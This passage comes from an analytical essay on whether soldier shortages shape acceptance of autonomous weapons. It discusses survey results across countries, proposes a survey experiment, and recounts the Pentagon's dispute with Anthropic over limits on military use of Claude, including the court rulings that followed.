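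The answers also depended on the question. Germans gave an average of 6.2 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. Yet they rated the autonomous defence system at 4.15, slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint. Many people seem to hold the principle but make an exception for a machine that defends their own side on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have met more opposition. Governments will probably meet less resistance if they call a new system defensive, as South Korea could with armed guard systems on its border.

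The averages probably also overstate support. In France, 28.5 percent of participants said they could not judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who objected to autonomous weapons on principle and older people were both more likely to give no rating.

The survey did not cover Japan, South Korea, Russia or Ukraine, the countries for which the sixth premise matters most, and it did not mention a shortage of soldiers. Researchers could test the premise directly by telling half the participants in a new survey that their army does not have enough soldiers, then asking everyone about the same autonomous weapon. If those told about the shortage were no more willing to accept the weapon, a government could not count on a shortage to increase public support for it.

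### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, the sharpest recent conflict over limits on autonomous weapons came when the armed forces were not short of recruits. The army had reached its 2025 target of 61,000 new soldiers four months early.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified work. It asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, which could include autonomous weapons, because American law does not forbid them and the directive permits them after a review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

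After the talks failed, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Within days, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement limited the same two uses. The government could therefore punish one supplier and still get similar models from another.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October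 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month.

The government's main concern in the dispute was whether the military or a private company decides, and nobody argued that the army needed autonomous weapons because it lacked soldiers. Speed probably mattered as well. The dispute became public shortly before the American strikes on Iran, and Jungherr and colleagues note reports that AI helped select an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. When software finds targets faster than people can examine them, human review becomes a bottleneck even in an army with plenty of staff.

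The American record is therefore evidence against the sixth premise. When the army was badly short of recruits in 2022 and 2023, the Pentagon renewed its commitment to human judgment, and in 2024 the United States voted for the UN resolution. After recruiting recovered, Washington voted against the next resolution, opposed a treaty mandate and fought a supplier over limits on autonomous weapons. The change of government in January 2025 explains this reversal much better than the number of recruits does.

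The dispute could still affect countries that are short of soldiers. South Korea and Japan buy many of their weapons from the United States. If American companies can no longer attach limits to their software, those two governments will have to write and enforce such limits themselves, with fewer and fewer people to do so.
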